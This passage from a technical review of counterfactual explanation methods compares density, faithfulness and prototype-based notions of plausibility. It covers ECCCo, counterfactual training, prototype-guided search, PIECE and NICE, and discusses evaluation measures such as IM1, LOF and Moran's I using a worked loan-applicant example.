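Real classifiers make mistakes, so Artelt and Hammer add a weaker theorem, which only requires the classifier to correctly classify the query and the closest dense-enough point of each other class. All classifiers that meet this condition give the same δ-plausible counterfactuals for that query.

For example, a second classifier might ignore x2 and accept anyone whose x1 is at least 7. It classifies all nine cases on file the same way as the original, and both classifiers accept (8.02, 3.20), so both have the same δ-plausible counterfactual. An applicant couldn't tell from it whether the classifier adds the two features or ignores x2. Min-Edit with straight-line distance would show the difference, because it would give (5,5) for the original and (7,4) for the second. Restricting the search to training cases doesn't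 reveal the difference either, because the nearest accepted case is (8,3) for both classifiers.

Artelt and Hammer tested their method on five datasets with two classifiers, softmax regression (a linear model) and a decision tree. The table gives the median Manhattan distance between query and counterfactual.

| Dataset | Linear model, no density condition | Decision tree, no density condition | Linear model, density condition | Decision tree, density condition |
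|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1.80 | 1.19 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Digits | 36.74 | 36.69 | 110.10 | 114.78 |
| Wine | 5.19 | 3.92 | 49.59 | 66.92 |
| Breast cancer | 33.26 | 0.01 | 81.47 | 22.27 |
| House prices | 5.0 | 0.01 | 9.54 | 14.92 |

The density condition made the counterfactuals more distant in every comparison, sometimes by a factor of more than a thousand. Artelt and Hammer also note that the two classifiers gave similar distances on iris and digits, and suggest that the weaker theorem's condition mostly held there. The distances alone are poor evidence for this, because on digits they were just as similar without the density condition, when the two classifiers produced different images. The images are more convincing, because with the density condition the two classifiers produced almost the same ones. On the other three datasets the distances differ a good deal, so the classifier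 still mattered.

Artelt and Hammer present the theorem as practically useful because it shows when one can leave the classifier out of the calculation. A loan applicant might also welcome the result, because advice that holds for every good classifier should still hold after the bank next updates its own. But the result is a problem for someone who wants to know how this particular classifier decides. A δ-plausible counterfactual correctly identifies a case that the classifier would accept, but when the theorem applies, they could have learned the same thing from the data. The counterfactual then shows where accepted applicants are found but reveals little about what the classifier does with their features.

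The same worry arises with images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, consider a classifier that relies on the background of a photograph instead of the object. A counterfactual should expose this, and they think a low-quality image that does so is arguably more valuable than a high-quality one that doesn't. They also warn that realism doesn't rule out adversarial examples, since a classifier can behave erratically even among realistic images. To address this, they train a smoother copy of the classifier and use it to guide the search, which stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes.

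### Faithful first, plausible second

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar objection to methods such as Revise, which rely on a surrogate, a second model that learns what the data look like. If the counterfactual looks realistic, that may be because of the surrogate rather than the classifier. The paper shows a handwritten 9 that three methods turn into a 7. The classifier gives all three results a very high probability of being a 7, so all three are valid. But Min-Edit's looks almost the same as the original, another looks like an adversarial example, and only Revise's looks much like a 7. Validity therefore can't be used to determine which of them best reflects the classifier.

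They propose a separate standard, faithfulness. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from p(x | y′), the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from pθ(x | y′), the distribution that the model with parameters θ has learned for that class.

An ordinary classifier doesn't output such a distribution, so Altmeyer and colleagues derive one from its logits, the raw scores a neural network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. They define an input's energy as the negative of its logit for the target class, and treat low-energy inputs as likely members of that class according to the model. To draw samples, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to lower their energy, while adding some noise.

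Their method, ECCCo, looks for the counterfactual that minimises

L(x′, y′) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ E(x′ | y′) + λ₃ Ω(x′)

The first term pushes the counterfactual into the target class, the second keeps it close to the query and the third lowers its energy. The last term penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which calibrates the model on held-out data and then lists the classes that the model can't reasonably rule out for an input. The penalty grows with the length of the list. No term rewards fit to the real data, so a counterfactual looks realistic only to the extent that the model has learned what realistic cases look like.

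Altmeyer and colleagues measured implausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual to a sample of real cases in the target class, and unfaithfulness as the average distance to samples drawn from the model. The implausibility score partly measures prototypicality, because it favours counterfactuals near the middle of the class. In the worked example, (9,3) scores 0.80, the real case (8,3) scores 1.17 and (5,5) scores 4.52.

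One experiment used data about Californian house prices to compare a group of ordinary networks with a group of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. With the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were less plausible than Min-Edit's, with an implausibility of 1.94 against 1.13. With the joint energy models they were more plausible, at 0.69 against 0.99. Revise's scores were almost the same for both groups, at 0.58 and 0.59. This supports the objection to surrogates, because someone who saw only Revise's counterfactuals could not tell that one group of networks had learned much less about the data than the other.

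Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations. This claim is stronger than their results support. On handwritten digits, ECCCo was less plausible than Min-Edit with both networks they report, including one designed for images. A variant that searches a simplified version of the input space did much better, scoring 0.306 against 0.420 for plain ECCCo on the simpler network (lower is better). But this variant derives its simplified space from the data, so it brings back a mild form of surrogate.

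The measure of faithfulness has problems too. ECCCo minimises the same energy that generates the samples used to score it, which favours it over competing methods. The logits of an ordinary classifier also probably carry little information about where data lie, since training only optimises them to separate the classes. If the acceptance score in the worked example is x1 + x2 − 10, it keeps rising with distance from the boundary. The point (20,20) then has a much lower energy than any real accepted case, although the data contain nobody like that. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots in this way unless carefully restrained.

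### Changing the model instead

If plausibility depends on what the model has learned, one can try to teach the model better. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the model is still learning, usually with ECCCo, and pair each with a real case x⁺ from the target class. They then add to the usual training loss a term

E(x⁺ | y′) − E(x′ | y′)

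Reducing this term lowers the energy of the real case and raises that of the counterfactual, so the model learns to treat the real one as more likely. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two effects cancel out. Another term uses unfinished counterfactuals, in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount. It trains the model to keep these in their original class, so that tiny changes to the input are less likely to change its prediction.

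They compared this with conventional training of the same kind of network on nine datasets, using two measures of implausibility. The first was again the average distance from the counterfactuals to real cases of the target class. The second compared the whole set of counterfactuals with the set of real cases, and is zero only if the two have the same distribution. The table shows how much each measure fell, with "n.s." for changes that were not statistically significant at the 1% level.

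| Dataset | Average distance | Difference in distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters (synthetic) | 26% | 51% |
| Concentric circles (synthetic) | 59% | 94% |
| Interlocking moons (synthetic) | 20% | n.s. |
| Overlapping clusters (synthetic) | n.s. | n.s. |
| Adult (census data) | n.s. | 34% |
| California housing | 11% | 63% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% |
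| Handwritten digits | 6% | n.s. |

Only the overlapping clusters showed no clear effect on either measure. There may have been little to gain, because a point just across the boundary already has real members of the target class around it. For the census data, Altmeyer and colleagues blame the many categorical features, which made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training. The second measure is almost uninformative for the digits, since the estimate was a 70% increase with a standard error of 218 percentage points.

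These figures cover valid counterfactuals only, and on some datasets the search failed more often after counterfactual training. The share of valid counterfactuals fell from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on the credit card data. Some of the improvement on these datasets could come from excluding the queries that were hardest to explain. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it dropped substantially.

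Training with counterfactuals generated by Revise tended to bring smaller improvements than training with those generated by ECCCo, and was more likely to make plausibility worse. This fits the earlier objection to surrogates, since training would do little to correct faults in a model that the counterfactuals hide.

Counterfactual training can start halfway through the training process, so a bank might not have to build its model from scratch. The bank would still end up with a different classifier, and a plausible counterfactual from the new one doesn't explain why the old one rejected an applicant.

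## Prototypicality: closeness to a typical class member

If plausibility is read as prototypicality, a counterfactual should be a clear case of the target class, close to a prototype and away from the borderline. A handwritten 7 with a curled top can fit the data well, because plenty of people write 7s that way, and still look a little like a 9. A plainer 7 would be a more prototypical counterfactual.

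Researchers who build this idea into their methods disagree about what the prototype is and whether it should be the same for every query.

### The loss of Van Looveren and Klaise

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms and changing nothing else takes the valuation over that line. The altered house still fits the data on houses in general, but its floor area is typical of a cheaper house, so it would look odd among the expensive ones. To avoid such results, they guide the search with a prototype of the target class. Their method looks for the change δ to the query x that minimises

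L = c · L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + L_AE + L_proto

The first four terms come from CEM-PN, Dhurandhar and colleagues' method. L_pred moves the query out of its original class. In Van Looveren and Klaise's experiments, L_pred stopped falling as soon as the class changed, so making the classifier more confident did not reduce it further.

The next two terms, together called an elastic net, enforce proximity. L_AE is the autoencoder penalty, which Van Looveren and Klaise make optional.

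The last term is new:

L_proto = θ‖ENC(x + δ) − proto‖₂²

ENC is the half of the autoencoder that compresses an input into a code, so this term measures distance to the prototype in latent space. To find the prototype, the method groups the training cases by their predicted class, ignoring their true labels. For each class other than the query's, it takes the K cases whose codes are closest to the query's code and averages those codes to get that class's prototype. The class with the closest prototype becomes the target. Seldon's *CFProto*, a guide to the method's software, explains that a user can also choose the target, for instance by steering a 9 towards a 7 when the closest prototype is a 4.

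### A prototype that depends on the query

Van Looveren and Klaise set K to 5 in their experiments on handwritten digits. The average of five neighbours is a local prototype, so two different 9s can have different prototypical 7s. The worked example shows the same effect, using the two features in place of the codes and setting K to 2. For the query (4,4), the two nearest accepted cases are (8,3) and (9,4), which average to (8.5, 3.5). For someone refused at (9,0), the two nearest are (9,2) and (9,3), which average to (9, 2.5). Averaging the whole accepted class gives (9,3) for both.

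The elastic net then pulls the counterfactual back from the prototype towards the query. Without the prediction, reconstruction and L1 terms, the loss is lowest at

x′ = (x + θp) / (1 + θ)

where p is the prototype. This is a weighted average of the query and the prototype. If θ is 3 and p is the class average (9,3), it gives (7.75, 3.25) for the query (4,4).

But the search doesn't return this point, because Van Looveren and Klaise keep every candidate that changes the class and return the one with the smallest elastic net penalty. If the search moves from (4,4) towards (9,3) in small steps, it enters the accepted region at (6.5, 3.5), and no later point on the line is closer to the query. So the search moves towards the prototype but returns the candidate closest to the query. That candidate is hardly a typical accepted case, since it lies 1.58 from both the accepted case (8,3) and the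 refused case (5,4).

Averaging more neighbours (a larger K) makes the prototype less local. On the digits, Van Looveren and Klaise found that their interpretability scores improved as K grew, but worsened when they averaged the whole class. They suggest that when K is small, the neighbours lie too close to the boundary to be typical, while the whole class includes cases that resemble other digits.

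The choice of K is easy to overlook. According to Seldon's reference page for the software, *alibi.explainers.cfproto*, the default is the whole class if the user supplies an encoder and the single nearest case if not. Two studies can therefore use the same method with very different prototypes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) used this software and describes it as encouraging both closeness to the query and fit to the data. The software produced valid counterfactuals for fewer than half of the test cases in each of three datasets, so guiding the search towards the target class doesn't guarantee a counterfactual in that class.

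### Choosing real cases that summarise a class

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed MMD-critic, which selects real cases to summarise a dataset. MMD-critic isn't a counterfactual method, but the case it selects from the target class could serve as a counterfactual explanation. Delaney and colleagues use its selections to measure how prototypical other counterfactuals are.

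The letters MMD stand for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ. For a class with n cases xᵢ and m chosen prototypes zⱼ,

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

with each sum running over all pairs. The function k measures similarity, usually as k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The first term is the same whichever prototypes one chooses. The second lowers the score when the prototypes resemble many members of the class, and the third raises it when they resemble one another.

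Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the case that gives the lowest MMD² until it has m prototypes. With the five accepted cases from the worked example and γ = 1, MMD² is 0.38 for (9,3) and 0.70 for each of the others, so the search picks (9,3) first.

The greedy search can miss the best set. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, gives conditions under which the search achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. These conditions are so strict that, with five cases, no two may have a similarity above 1/162, whereas neighbours in the worked example have a similarity of 0.37.

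### A box around the prototype

Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, treat the prototype as a limit on the search. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training cases. Their method finds the closest valid counterfactual to the query, subject to

|x′ₖ − vₖ| ≤ ε for every feature k

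where v is the prototype of the target class. The permitted region is a box around v, and its size determines how much the prototype matters. In the worked example, with v at the class average (9,3), the counterfactuals for (4,4) are:

| ε | Counterfactual | Distance to query | Distance to prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9,3) | 5.10 | 0 |
| 1 | (8,4) | 4.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (7,4) | 3.00 | 2.24 |
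| 3 | (6,4) | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| 4 | (5,5) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

At ε = 4 the box has no effect, so the result is the closest accepted point. At ε = 1 the classifier accepts every point in the box, so it no longer affects the result. Artelt and Hammer proved that the same difficulty arises with strict density requirements.

A box also limits each feature separately, so its corners may combine values that never occur together. With 100 features, a corner is 10ε from the prototype in a straight line. Because the same ε applies to every feature, a box makes little sense for ages and incomes unless they are on a common scale. On data about diabetes patients, adding the box barely changed the scores that Salazar and colleagues report, perhaps because it was too large to rule out much.

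### Replacing what is unusual

PIECE, the method for images in Kenny and Keane's (2020) *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, changes only the features of the query that would be unusual in the target class, without using a single prototype. These features are the values that a neural network computes in its last layer before scoring the classes, not pixels. Each value is either zero (inactive) or positive.

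For every feature i, PIECE looks at the training images that the classifier puts in the target class. It records the share qᵢ in which the feature is active and fits a curve fᵢ to the active values, so that

p(xᵢ) = 1 − qᵢ if xᵢ = 0, and qᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) if xᵢ > 0

PIECE treats a feature of the query as exceptional if fewer than 5% of the class share its state, whether active or inactive. An active feature is also exceptional if fewer than 5% of the class have an active value that low, or one that high. PIECE replaces an exceptional value with the expected one only if this moves the classifier towards the target class. It then uses a second network, trained to generate realistic images, to find an image whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones.

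In the worked example, suppose we fit a bell curve to each feature of the accepted cases. An x1 of 4 is far below the accepted values, which average 9. An x2 of 4 is a little high, but about 6% of the curve lies above it, so it isn't unusual enough to change. PIECE therefore changes only x1, to 9, which gives (9,4). This happens to be a real accepted case, and unlike the class average, it doesn't require the applicant to lower x2.

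Kenny and Keane took the idea from psychology. When people hear that Bill died in a crash on an unusual route home, they tend to imagine that he had taken his normal one. The parallel is loose, because the normal route is Bill's own, whereas PIECE takes its norms from a class that the query isn't in.

### Typical is not the same as well supported

When a class forms a single cluster, a strict density requirement comes close to prototypicality, but representativeness usually requires only a minimum density. An ordinary member such as (8,3) can fit the data without being central, so a method that requires only fit does not need to move it to (9,3).

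The two readings give different results when a class has more than one cluster. Suppose the bank also accepts applicants at (3,8), (3,9), (3,10), (2,9) and (4,9), a mirror image of the first group. The average of all ten accepted cases is (6,6). The classifier accepts this point because its coordinates sum to 12, but no applicant in the data resembles it. It lies 3.61 from the nearest accepted case and only 2.24 from the refused cases at (4,5) and (5,4). It is therefore a perfect counterfactual when measured by closeness to the class average, but a bad one in the target-class sense of representativeness.

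The table shows what each device gives for the query (4,4). The first three rows give the prototype, and the last two give the counterfactual itself.

| Device | One cluster | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two nearest cases | (8.5, 3.5) | (5.5, 5.5) |
| Single nearest case | (8,3) | (8,3) or (3,8) |
| MMD-critic, one prototype per cluster, γ = 1 | (9,3) | (9,3) and (3,9) |
| Box with ε = 1 around the class average | (8,4) | (5,5) |
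| PIECE, with bell curves | (9,4) | (4,4), unchanged |

A local average is usually safe if the query is closer to one cluster than to the other. For (5,4), the three nearest accepted cases all belong to the first cluster and average about (8.67, 3.33). But (4,4) is equally far from both clusters, so its two nearest cases come from different ones and their average falls in the gap. (Van Looveren and Klaise average codes, and a good encoder might bring the clusters together, though nothing in the loss requires it to.)

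The box does no better, because when centred on (6,6) it contains no accepted cases, and its closest point is (5,5), which a search for proximity alone would also have found. Salazar and colleagues don't specify how to compute the prototype, so one could avoid this problem by centring the box on a real case.

PIECE fails differently, by changing neither feature and leaving the applicant refused. A bell curve fitted to the ten x1 values has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 3.1, so PIECE treats a value of 4 as normal, and the same is true for x2. For an applicant at (0,0), PIECE would return (6,6). In Kenny and Keane's experiments, the single-peaked curves fitted the network's features reasonably well and PIECE always produced a counterfactual, so this failure may be rare with images.

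Using MMD-critic or the single nearest case keeps the prototype out of empty space, because both methods select only real cases. But a real case isn't always typical, and the nearest one, (8,3), is on the edge of its cluster. MMD-critic can also start at the edge if γ is small, because distant cases then still count as similar. At γ = 0.01, its first choice is (8,3) or one of three other cases equally close to (6,6). Even when Van Looveren and Klaise use a single real case as the prototype, the counterfactual can end up in the empty space between that case and the query.

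### What a typical example leaves out

The main objection to prototypicality is that a typical example may give little information about the query. If a bank showed everyone the MMD-critic prototype, the applicants at (4,4) and (9,0) would both see (9,3). Neither could tell from it how far they fell short, which was 2 in total for the first and 1 for the second. Like a δ-plausible counterfactual, the prototype also does little to show where the boundary is.

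Van Looveren and Klaise reduce the classifier's role further in one version of their method, which drops the prediction term to speed up the search. Without access to a network's inner workings, estimating the slope of that term for an image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 1,568 predictions at every step. Dropping the term reduces this to one prediction per step, to check whether the class has changed. The classifier still labels the cases that form the prototype, but the search no longer uses its probabilities to decide which pixels to change.

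Kim and colleagues also think that prototypes alone are rarely enough, so MMD-critic adds "criticisms", which are real cases that the prototypes represent poorly. In a pilot study that Jitkrittum reproduces, people assigned animal photographs to groups after seeing examples of each. They were right 75% of the time with prototypes alone, 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, and 55% with randomly chosen examples. Only four people took part, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Criticisms are unusual members of a class, but they aren't necessarily borderline and needn't resemble the query.

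Defenders of prototypes can reply that people often care more about what was missing than about the boundary. Delaney and colleagues report that when a classifier mistook a sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom, people who corrected the sketch added rotor blades. A typical helicopter shows the missing blades, but an image with only a few altered pixels doesn't.

Delaney and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in which 1,150 people drew common objects for a classifier. Some then saw other drawings of the object they had tried to draw, such as avocados, while others saw similar drawings of different objects, such as pears. When the classifier misclassified a drawing, only the examples of the intended object improved people's understanding and their opinion of the system. Delaney and colleagues count the pears as the counterfactuals. But if the classifier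 misclassifies an avocado, the target class is "avocado", so the result arguably favours showing people members of the target class, though it doesn't show that those members need to be typical.

The reply works best for misread images, where the query actually belongs to the target class but lacks something its members usually have. A refused loan applicant isn't an accepted applicant with a feature missing, and may only want to know the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. PIECE's counterfactual for the applicant at (4,4) is (9,4). It shows that x1 was too low and leaves x2 unchanged, but it raises x1 by 5 when an increase of 2 would have been enough.

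## Computational comparisons of the three readings

Most papers that propose a counterfactual method compare it with earlier methods by computing scores. Each score is a proxy for one of the three readings of plausibility, but two proxies for the same reading can rank the same methods differently.

### The measures

Proximity has the simplest measures, the L1 distance Σ|xₖ − x′ₖ| and the L2 distance √Σ(xₖ − x′ₖ)². Both are calculated from only the query and the counterfactual, so they don't depend on any class.

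The local outlier factor (LOF) measures whether a point is more isolated than its neighbours are. Let reach(a, b) be the distance from a to b, or the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger. The density at a is 1 divided by the average reach from a to its k nearest cases. Then

LOF(x′) = (average density at the k nearest cases to x′) / (density at x′)

An LOF value near 1 is normal, and a much higher one marks an outlier. Delaney and colleagues use ten neighbours and a version centred on zero, in which higher is better. LOF depends on class only if the comparison cases are restricted to that class. In the worked example with k = 2, the candidates (5,5), (8,3) and (9,3) all score between 0.97 and 1.11 against the pooled data, but (5,5) scores about 3 against the accepted cases alone.

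The average distance to target-class cases is

(1/n) Σ d(x′, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over n real cases of the target class. This is Altmeyer and colleagues' implausibility score.

The trust score compares two classes. Liedeker and colleagues compute it as

d_other / d_target

where each d is the average distance from the counterfactual to its k nearest cases in a class, and "other" is whichever other class is closest. A score below 1 means that the counterfactual lies nearer to another class than to its own. With their settings, L1 distance and k = 3, the trust score is 0.31 for (5,5), 4.67 for (8,3) and 8.50 for (9,3).

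IM1, which Van Looveren and Klaise introduced, also compares two classes. It uses one autoencoder trained on the target class y′ and another trained on the original class y:

IM1(x′) = ‖x′ − AE_y′(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_y(x′)‖² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A score below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the image better than the other autoencoder does. Because IM1 is a ratio, it does not reflect how large the errors are. Two errors of 2 give a score of about 1, and so do two errors of 40. Errors of 30 and 40 give 0.75, which counts as a better score even though both autoencoders rebuild the image badly. IM1 therefore measures which of the two classes an image resembles more, and an image that resembles neither can still score well.

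Monte Carlo dropout measures how sure the classifier is. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network. One runs the counterfactual through the network T times, with different units off each time, and averages the probability of the target class:

mean = (1/T) Σ p(y′ | x′, Θₜ)

where Θₜ is the network on run t. A high mean and a low standard deviation count as signs of a good fit to the data. The standard deviation can mislead by itself, because a network may be consistently sure that the image does not belong to the target class. When Delaney and colleagues tested four methods on drawings from five classes, Revise had the lowest standard deviation (0.03) but also the lowest mean (0.16), which is less than guessing would give.

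R%-substitutability applies to a whole set of counterfactuals. One uses them as the training data for a nearest-neighbour classifier and tests it on real images:

R% = 100 × (accuracy with counterfactuals) / (accuracy with a reference set)

For digits, Delaney and colleagues used 50 MMD-critic prototypes as the reference, which gave an accuracy of 75.57%. Van Looveren and Klaise's method did best of the four, with an accuracy of about 37%, or 49.25% of the reference accuracy (R%).

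For prototypicality, Delaney and colleagues use Grad-Cos, which compares a counterfactual with a prototype p from the point of view of the network's training:

Grad-Cos(x′, p) = ∇ℓ(x′) · ∇ℓ(p) / (‖∇ℓ(x′)‖ ‖∇ℓ(p)‖)

The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the network's loss on an image would change with each parameter. A score near 1 means the same adjustments would reduce the loss on both images. In the worked example, suppose the classifier is a logistic regression and the prototype is (9,3). With every point labelled as accepted, (8,3) scores 0.999 and (5,5) scores 0.895. The unchanged query, (4,4), scores 0.894, so moving it across the boundary to (5,5) barely changes the score.

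| Measure | Reading | Better | Relative to a class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 distance | proximity | lower | no |
| LOF | representativeness | lower | only if the cases come from one class |
| IM1 | representativeness | lower | target against original |
| Dropout mean | representativeness | higher | target |
| R%-substitutability | representativeness | higher | target, through the labels |
| Average distance to target-class cases | representativeness, partly prototypicality | lower | target |
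| Trust score | representativeness | higher | target against the nearest other class |
| Grad-Cos | prototypicality | higher | target |

### How well the measures work

Delaney and colleagues' results for digits show how much the choice of measure matters. Among the four methods they tested, Revise had the best LOF score (0.32, against 0.08 for the next best) but the worst IM1 and dropout mean, although all three are supposed to measure representativeness.

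Some disagreement between measures is harmless if they capture different things, but Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found cases where a measure seems wrong. They compared Min-Edit, Van Looveren and Klaise's method, and their own method, which uses one network to classify and generate images. In one example, an altered 7 that still looked like a 7 scored about ten times better than a clear 9 on a combination of L1 and L2 distance.

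The measures of fit worked better on simple data than on complex data. The simplest test used digit images with random labels, where ten pixels in the top left corner encoded the label. A good counterfactual should change those pixels and leave the digit alone. Hvilshøj and colleagues' method did this, and its IM1 was 0.68, against 1.03 and 1.22 for the others (lower is better). When the task was to add or remove makeup in photographs of faces, IM1 was 0.98 for Min-Edit, 0.99 for the prototype-guided method and 1.03 for their own. Their method now scored slightly worse than the other two, although only its faces looked realistic to them.

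They propose checking counterfactuals with an oracle, a second classifier trained separately, because tiny changes that alter one network's classification often don't alter another's. The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals that both classifiers put in the same class. On the faces, it was 83% for Min-Edit, 33% for the prototype-guided method and 90% for their own method. The score also depends on technical choices. When they rescaled the pixels of the same digit counterfactuals from a range of −0.5 to 0.5 to a range of 0 to 1 and retrained the scoring models, Min-Edit's oracle score fell from 73% to 48%. Each measure still had the same best method, so comparing methods within one study may be safe even when comparing scores between papers isn't.

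*DA-DGCEx* (2021) gives another example of IM1 being misleading. Two counterfactuals from Van Looveren and Klaise's method had much better IM1 scores than those from the paper's own method, but looked less realistic. As with the faces, the researchers judged realism by eye, and their own method was in the comparison.

### Five methods and every target class

Kareem and colleagues tested whether such disagreements persist on a larger scale. They used six network architectures for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and three for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They took 100 images and tried to turn each one into an image of every other class.

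Of the five methods, the one Kareem and colleagues call Min-Edit is a baseline from the work on PIECE, not the method of Wachter and colleagues. Min-Edit and C-Min-Edit both search the latent space of a generative model, and C-Min-Edit adds a penalty for distance. Alibi-CF, which changes the pixels directly, is the closest to Wachter and colleagues' method. The other two are PIECE itself and Van Looveren and Klaise's alibi-Proto-CF.

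Kareem and colleagues' "implausibility" score also has a misleading name. They adapt a measure based on the average distance to target-class cases, replacing distance with structural similarity, which compares the local patterns of two images. Higher scores are therefore better, so the table below calls the measure "similarity". Each cell gives the result for digits first and photographs second.

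| Method | Success | L2 | IM1 | Similarity | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% / 99% | 15.7 / 16.1 | 3.31 / 1.05 | 0.56 / 0.010 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| Min-Edit (latent) | 62% / 98% | 15.8 / 16.1 | 3.46 / 1.05 | 0.57 / 0.010 | 0.70 / 0.86 |
| PIECE | 27% / 75% | 15.5 / 15.3 | 3.03 / 1.04 | 0.57 / 0.011 | 0.70 / 0.87 |
| alibi-CF | 61% / 92% | 5.4 / 32.1 | 1.60 / 1.08 | 0.50 / −0.006 | 0.68 / 0.82 |
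| alibi-Proto-CF | 67% / 66% | 23.7 / 36.7 | 1.08 / 1.02 | 0.14 / −0.007 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

Moran's I comes from geography, and Kareem and colleagues propose it as a new check on counterfactual images. It measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values:

I = (n/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of pixels and x̄ is their average value. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixel j is one of the eight around pixel i and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Smooth patches move I towards 1, random noise gives about 0, and a checkerboard gives a negative value. In a single row of four pixels, where only adjacent pixels count as neighbours, the values 0, 0, 1, 1 give I = 0.33, and the values 0, 1, 0, 1 give I = −1.

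Moran's I is calculated from the image alone, without other data or a class, so it can detect noise but not a clear image of the wrong thing. In one example, the original 7 scored 0.723 and a counterfactual 3 scored 0.728. The prototype-guided method's version, which had a checkerboard pattern in one corner, scored 0.451.

IM1 and similarity were almost unrelated across individual counterfactuals. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.014 for digits and −0.066 for photographs. Since a low IM1 and a high similarity both count as good, perfect agreement would give −1. Moran's I agreed somewhat better with similarity. Its correlation was 0.262 for digits and 0.17 for photographs, and perfect agreement would give +1. Kareem and colleagues think this agreement came mostly from the prototype-guided method, which scored badly on both measures.

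On both datasets, the prototype-guided method had the best IM1 and the worst Moran's I. This may be because IM1 is a ratio of two autoencoders' reconstruction errors. If the method leaves noise that neither autoencoder can rebuild, both errors are large and their ratio is close to 1. The method's IM1 scores of 1.08 and 1.02 fit this explanation, and they are good only relative to the other methods' scores. No method averaged below 1 on either dataset, so on average none produced images that the target-class autoencoder rebuilt better than the original-class autoencoder did.

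For three of the methods, IM1 scores on the digits also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10 around a mean of about 3, so a few extreme images probably had a large effect on the mean. On the photographs, similarity was close to zero for every method, so it hardly distinguished them.

A method's success rate depended heavily on the target class. On the digits, PIECE reached 27% of all targets, but it reached at least one target for 79% of the images. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts and a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. A study that lets each method choose an easy target can therefore make the methods look far more reliable than they are. In Kenny and Keane's own experiments, by contrast, PIECE always produced a counterfactual. Kareem and colleagues attribute the failures to time limits, settings that restricted the search too much and bugs in the original code.

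Such failures make the other columns harder to compare, because those columns cover only counterfactuals that reached the target class. PIECE's scores on the digits cover the quarter of cases in which it succeeded, which were probably the easiest. The correlations seem to cover a different set. Those for the digits use 22,877 counterfactuals, but the success rates imply only about 15,400 successes, so they probably include some failed attempts. The methods also ran in two software frameworks with separately trained networks, whose accuracy on the photographs differed by up to about five percentage points. Kareem and colleagues don't explain why alibi-CF, which is meant to stay close to the query, moved twice as far from it on the photographs as the methods that search a latent space.

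### One algorithm tuned three ways

When different methods are compared, the effect of each method's goal is hard to separate from the effect of its search and code quality. A cleaner test keeps the algorithm the same and changes only the goal. Brughmans and Martens (2021) did this in *NICE* on ten tabular datasets with two classifiers, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network.

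NICE starts from the query and finds the nearest real case that the classifier correctly puts in the other class. It then copies feature values from that neighbour into the query, one at a time, until the class changes. In the worked example, the neighbour is (8,3), and copying x1 gives (8,4), which the classifier accepts. With more features, the order matters, and three versions of NICE choose it differently. At each step, the sparsity version copies the value that moves the classifier's score furthest towards the other class. The proximity version divides that movement by the distance added, and the plausibility version weighs it against the change in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A fourth version returns the neighbour unaltered.

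Brughmans and Martens ranked these versions and four other algorithms from 1 (best) to 8 for every query. The table gives average ranks for the random forest. The last column gives the share of counterfactuals that also change the class in the neural network.

| Version of NICE | Proximity | Sparsity | Autoencoder error | Distance to five nearest cases | Valid for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
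| Sparsity | 2.32 | 2.07 | 4.49 | 4.77 | 38.7% |
| Proximity | 2.09 | 2.88 | 4.56 | 4.72 | 34.4% |
| Plausibility | 4.04 | 4.10 | 3.53 | 3.46 | 52.7% |
| Unaltered neighbour | 5.78 | 6.01 | 3.79 | 2.20 | 68.8% |

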